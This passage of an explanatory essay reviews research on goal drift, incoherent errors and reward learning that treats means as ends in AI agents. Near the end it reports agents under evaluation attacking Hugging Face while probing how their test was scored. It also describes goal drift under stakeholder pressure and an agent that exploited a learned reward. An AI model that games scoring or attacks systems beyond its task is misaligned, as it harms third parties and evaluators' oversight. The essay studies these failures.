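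A follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes. The tests first establish what the agent can do, then vary the environment and add goals. The agent handled changes that left the task equally difficult, and goals that were means to other goals, but harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The probes test whether information about the goal can be recovered from the activations before and after the agent reasons.

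Probing a network is a step towards learning how it chooses actions, as we could by reading Alice's poker program instead of just watching her call. But even if a probe finds a goal's location in the network, the network may not use that location to choose actions, just as the heating program never used the engineer's comment.

### Drifting away from the prompt

An agent given an end in its prompt might lose it during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) looked for this in a simulated investment firm in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The prompt makes the agent a portfolio manager and gives it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the firm invests in. In each round, which represents three months, the agent receives news and prices and buys or sells shares.

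In the first experiment, the agent also receives news stories and emails that favour a competing goal. Stakeholders might complain, for example, that the firm should care more about profits. None of the messages contains a direct order to change the goal. The drift score measures how much these pressures reduce the share of its budget that the agent spends in line with its original goal. If the share is 80 per cent in a run without the pressures and 60 per cent with them, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

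The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits. Calling it the agent's "one and only goal" in the prompt reduced drift significantly in every case.

The agents that drifted may not have failed at anything. A human manager whose employers kept writing to her about emissions might reasonably conclude that they no longer wanted her to maximise profits. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance by arguing that a change of strategy would help pension funds. Developers train models to have these qualities, so the messages may have worked by appealing to another end the agent already had.

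In the second, more revealing experiment, the prompt tells the agent to maximise profits for a while as a means to reducing emissions later, and to switch back once the firm meets a condition, such as reaching a given size. It also tells the agent to sell its high-emission shares after the switch. The agent can now drift through action, by buying the wrong shares, or through inaction, by failing to sell the ones it already has.

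Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profits, and drifted only slightly through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. The models generally drifted more through inaction than through action. When no emails or news stories pushed it towards profits, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares after the switch, but the longer it had pursued profits, the more of the wrong shares it kept.

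Haiku's behaviour is probably the best candidate for a means-end failure in any of these studies. Its purchases suggest that it was again aiming to reduce emissions, and its prompt said that this involved selling. It skipped one step towards that end while taking others, as Anna does when she rinses her goggles and ignores the form. To be confident, we would also need to know that the model still represented selling as required when it chose its trades. If it had lost track of the instruction, its case would be closer to ignorance.

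GPT-4o mini may be different. At the end of the runs that combined switching with outside pressure, Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goals. Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its original one, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. Across the models, such statements were associated with higher drift. If an agent has dropped the end in its prompt, much as Anna drops the race at noon, and adopted profit instead, it commits no means-end failure by keeping profitable shares. But these statements are weak evidence, because the long record of profit-seeking that influenced the agent's trades may also have influenced what it wrote about its goal. Arike and colleagues chose to score trades because such reports can be unreliable.

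Arike and colleagues also investigated what caused the drift. When they padded the record with one repeated token, so that the original instructions were just as far back, there was much less drift in most cases. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Someone who drives to her old office on the first morning of a new job makes a similar mistake, without having readopted the old job as an end. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

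Like Everitt and colleagues, they take the end in the prompt as the standard, and they measure failure as departure from that end over time, whatever the cause. They studied one environment and two goals, and they advise against using the test to compare later models because the best of the four models tested already scored close to zero.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied somewhat newer models and asked whether very capable systems will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions further no goal. They note that a language model is not naturally an optimiser. Developers have to train it both to act like one and to have the right goals, and either part of the training could fall short.

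Their method is to give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the heating program should choose 20 degrees, and we run it twice on the same morning. The table uses squared differences to measure error.

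| Temperatures chosen | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 | 24 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 and 24 | 20 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 20 and 24 | 22 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on real tasks, including multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and software bugs to fix. The models usually attempted each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers replaced squared differences with a measure suited to probabilities. For software, they recorded which automated tests each fix passed.

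In all these settings, the models' failures became less consistent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the *same* science question or software fault, the longer attempts were about as successful overall but still had much higher error-incoherence.

The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and perhaps less consistent on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue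 it consistently. Averaging several answers to a question reduced variance, but averaging cannot correct an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The failure-based definition divides failures differently. The paper uses "coherence" to mean sameness of results across repeated attempts, whereas means-end coherence is a relation between an agent's attitudes at one time.

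A program that always chooses 24 degrees may be aiming for 24. Or it may be aiming for 20 with a thermometer that reads four degrees too low, in which case it has a false belief, like the man with the petrol. Someone who neglects her paperwork before every race is also consistent, but she commits a means-end failure each time. Conversely, varied errors need not be malfunctions. A pupil who doesn't know the answer may guess differently on each attempt, and a pupil determined to fail a multiple-choice test can pick a different wrong answer every time. The second pupil's errors would score high on incoherence even though he has a single, stable end.

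This study's standard is the evaluator's right answer, not an end that the model has shown signs of having. Hägele and colleagues recognise that bias makes sense only relative to a target. They also note that bias can arise either because a model departs from its training objective or because that objective departs from what people intended. They believe the second problem was not significant in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate wherever developers specify objectives badly. Their results are therefore more informative about how reliably models reach a known answer than about what a model with an unwanted end would do.

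### Turning means into ends

Training can go wrong in this way when it rewards the steps that lead to what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which even slightly confusing means with ends has terrible results. Reward functions, which score outcomes during training, often come from human choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that cannot tell the difference may serve her vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

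We can describe the example's three states as Anna waiting for a race, filling in the entry form, and racing. On most days she waits, which has a reward of 0. On each waiting day there is a small chance, ε, that a race opens for entries and she moves on to the form. A day on the form is tedious and has a reward of −1. She can then submit the form and race the next day, for a reward of M, or spend another day on it. After a race she goes back to waiting.

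Suppose that ε is 0.01 and M is 100. If Anna always submits the form, she waits 100 days on average, spends one day on the form and races for one day. Her average daily reward is:

(0 − 1 + 100) / 102 ≈ 0.97

Now suppose that a machine manages her days and has learned a reward function that is correct except that it gives 5 for a day with the form, because it has seen her choose forms in order to race. By this function, the two policies score:

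Submit the form and race: (0 + 5 + 100) / 102 ≈ 1.03 a day

Stay with the form for ever: 5 a day

The machine will keep Anna filling in forms forever, which makes her true average −1, the worst possible in the example. Racing is still worth twenty times as much as form-filling under the machine's own function, but each race requires another long wait, while a form is always available.

The general result uses the idea of a state's *value*, which includes the rewards that one can expect to follow from it. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if, after adjusting its scale and starting point, it equals

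(1 − β) r + β V

where r is the true reward, V is the value and β is greater than 0 and at most 1. They prove that however small β is, the outcome in the three-state example is as bad as possible once M is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this confusion. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards they have just seen, but people also look ahead. If they compare single steps in this way, and the method has unlimited data, it learns V in place of r.

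The proof about slight confusion covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems. But they cite an earlier experiment with a similar result. An agent trained on learned rewards for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder to get to a key, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Reaching the top was a step towards finishing the level, and the learned function rewarded the agent for being there.

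Failure here is measured against the human's end, and by that standard the machine does as badly as it can. By the failure-based definition, it commits no means-end failure if maximising the learned reward really is its end, because it takes exactly the means that end calls for. The fault lies in training, which gave the machine one of Anna's means as an end. The condition about the machine's end matters for language models, which may not be trying to maximise the reward used to train them.

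### Working for the score

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the test was scored, not by wanting to steal the answers. They believed, apparently wrongly, that the scoring would take account of how they had reached a result. METR had records of the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, but the records were incomplete, and there was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

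If METR is right about the motive, the agents probably did not malfunction in the sense that Anna did. They planned, worked together and kept returning to the same aim, which suggests they had an end. Studying the scoring makes sense as a means to a passing score. Their mistake about the scoring explains why they studied it for so long, so we need not suppose that the study had become an end in itself, like the forms in the example. Acting on a false belief about means is not a means-end failure, and neither is exceeding the limits of a task, unless staying within them was one of the agents' own ends.

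People at OpenAI can still say that the system malfunctioned, but only by the standard of the end they imposed on it. The incident suggests that agents can sometimes pursue an unwanted end consistently over a long period. It does not refute Hägele and colleagues, whose finding is about how errors vary over many attempts.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace the causes of such incidents, and in particular to check whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour. If they found that training had rewarded high scores however the agents obtained them, that would support the view that a passing score was the agents' end. Developers would also know what to change, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong end does not need to get better at taking means.
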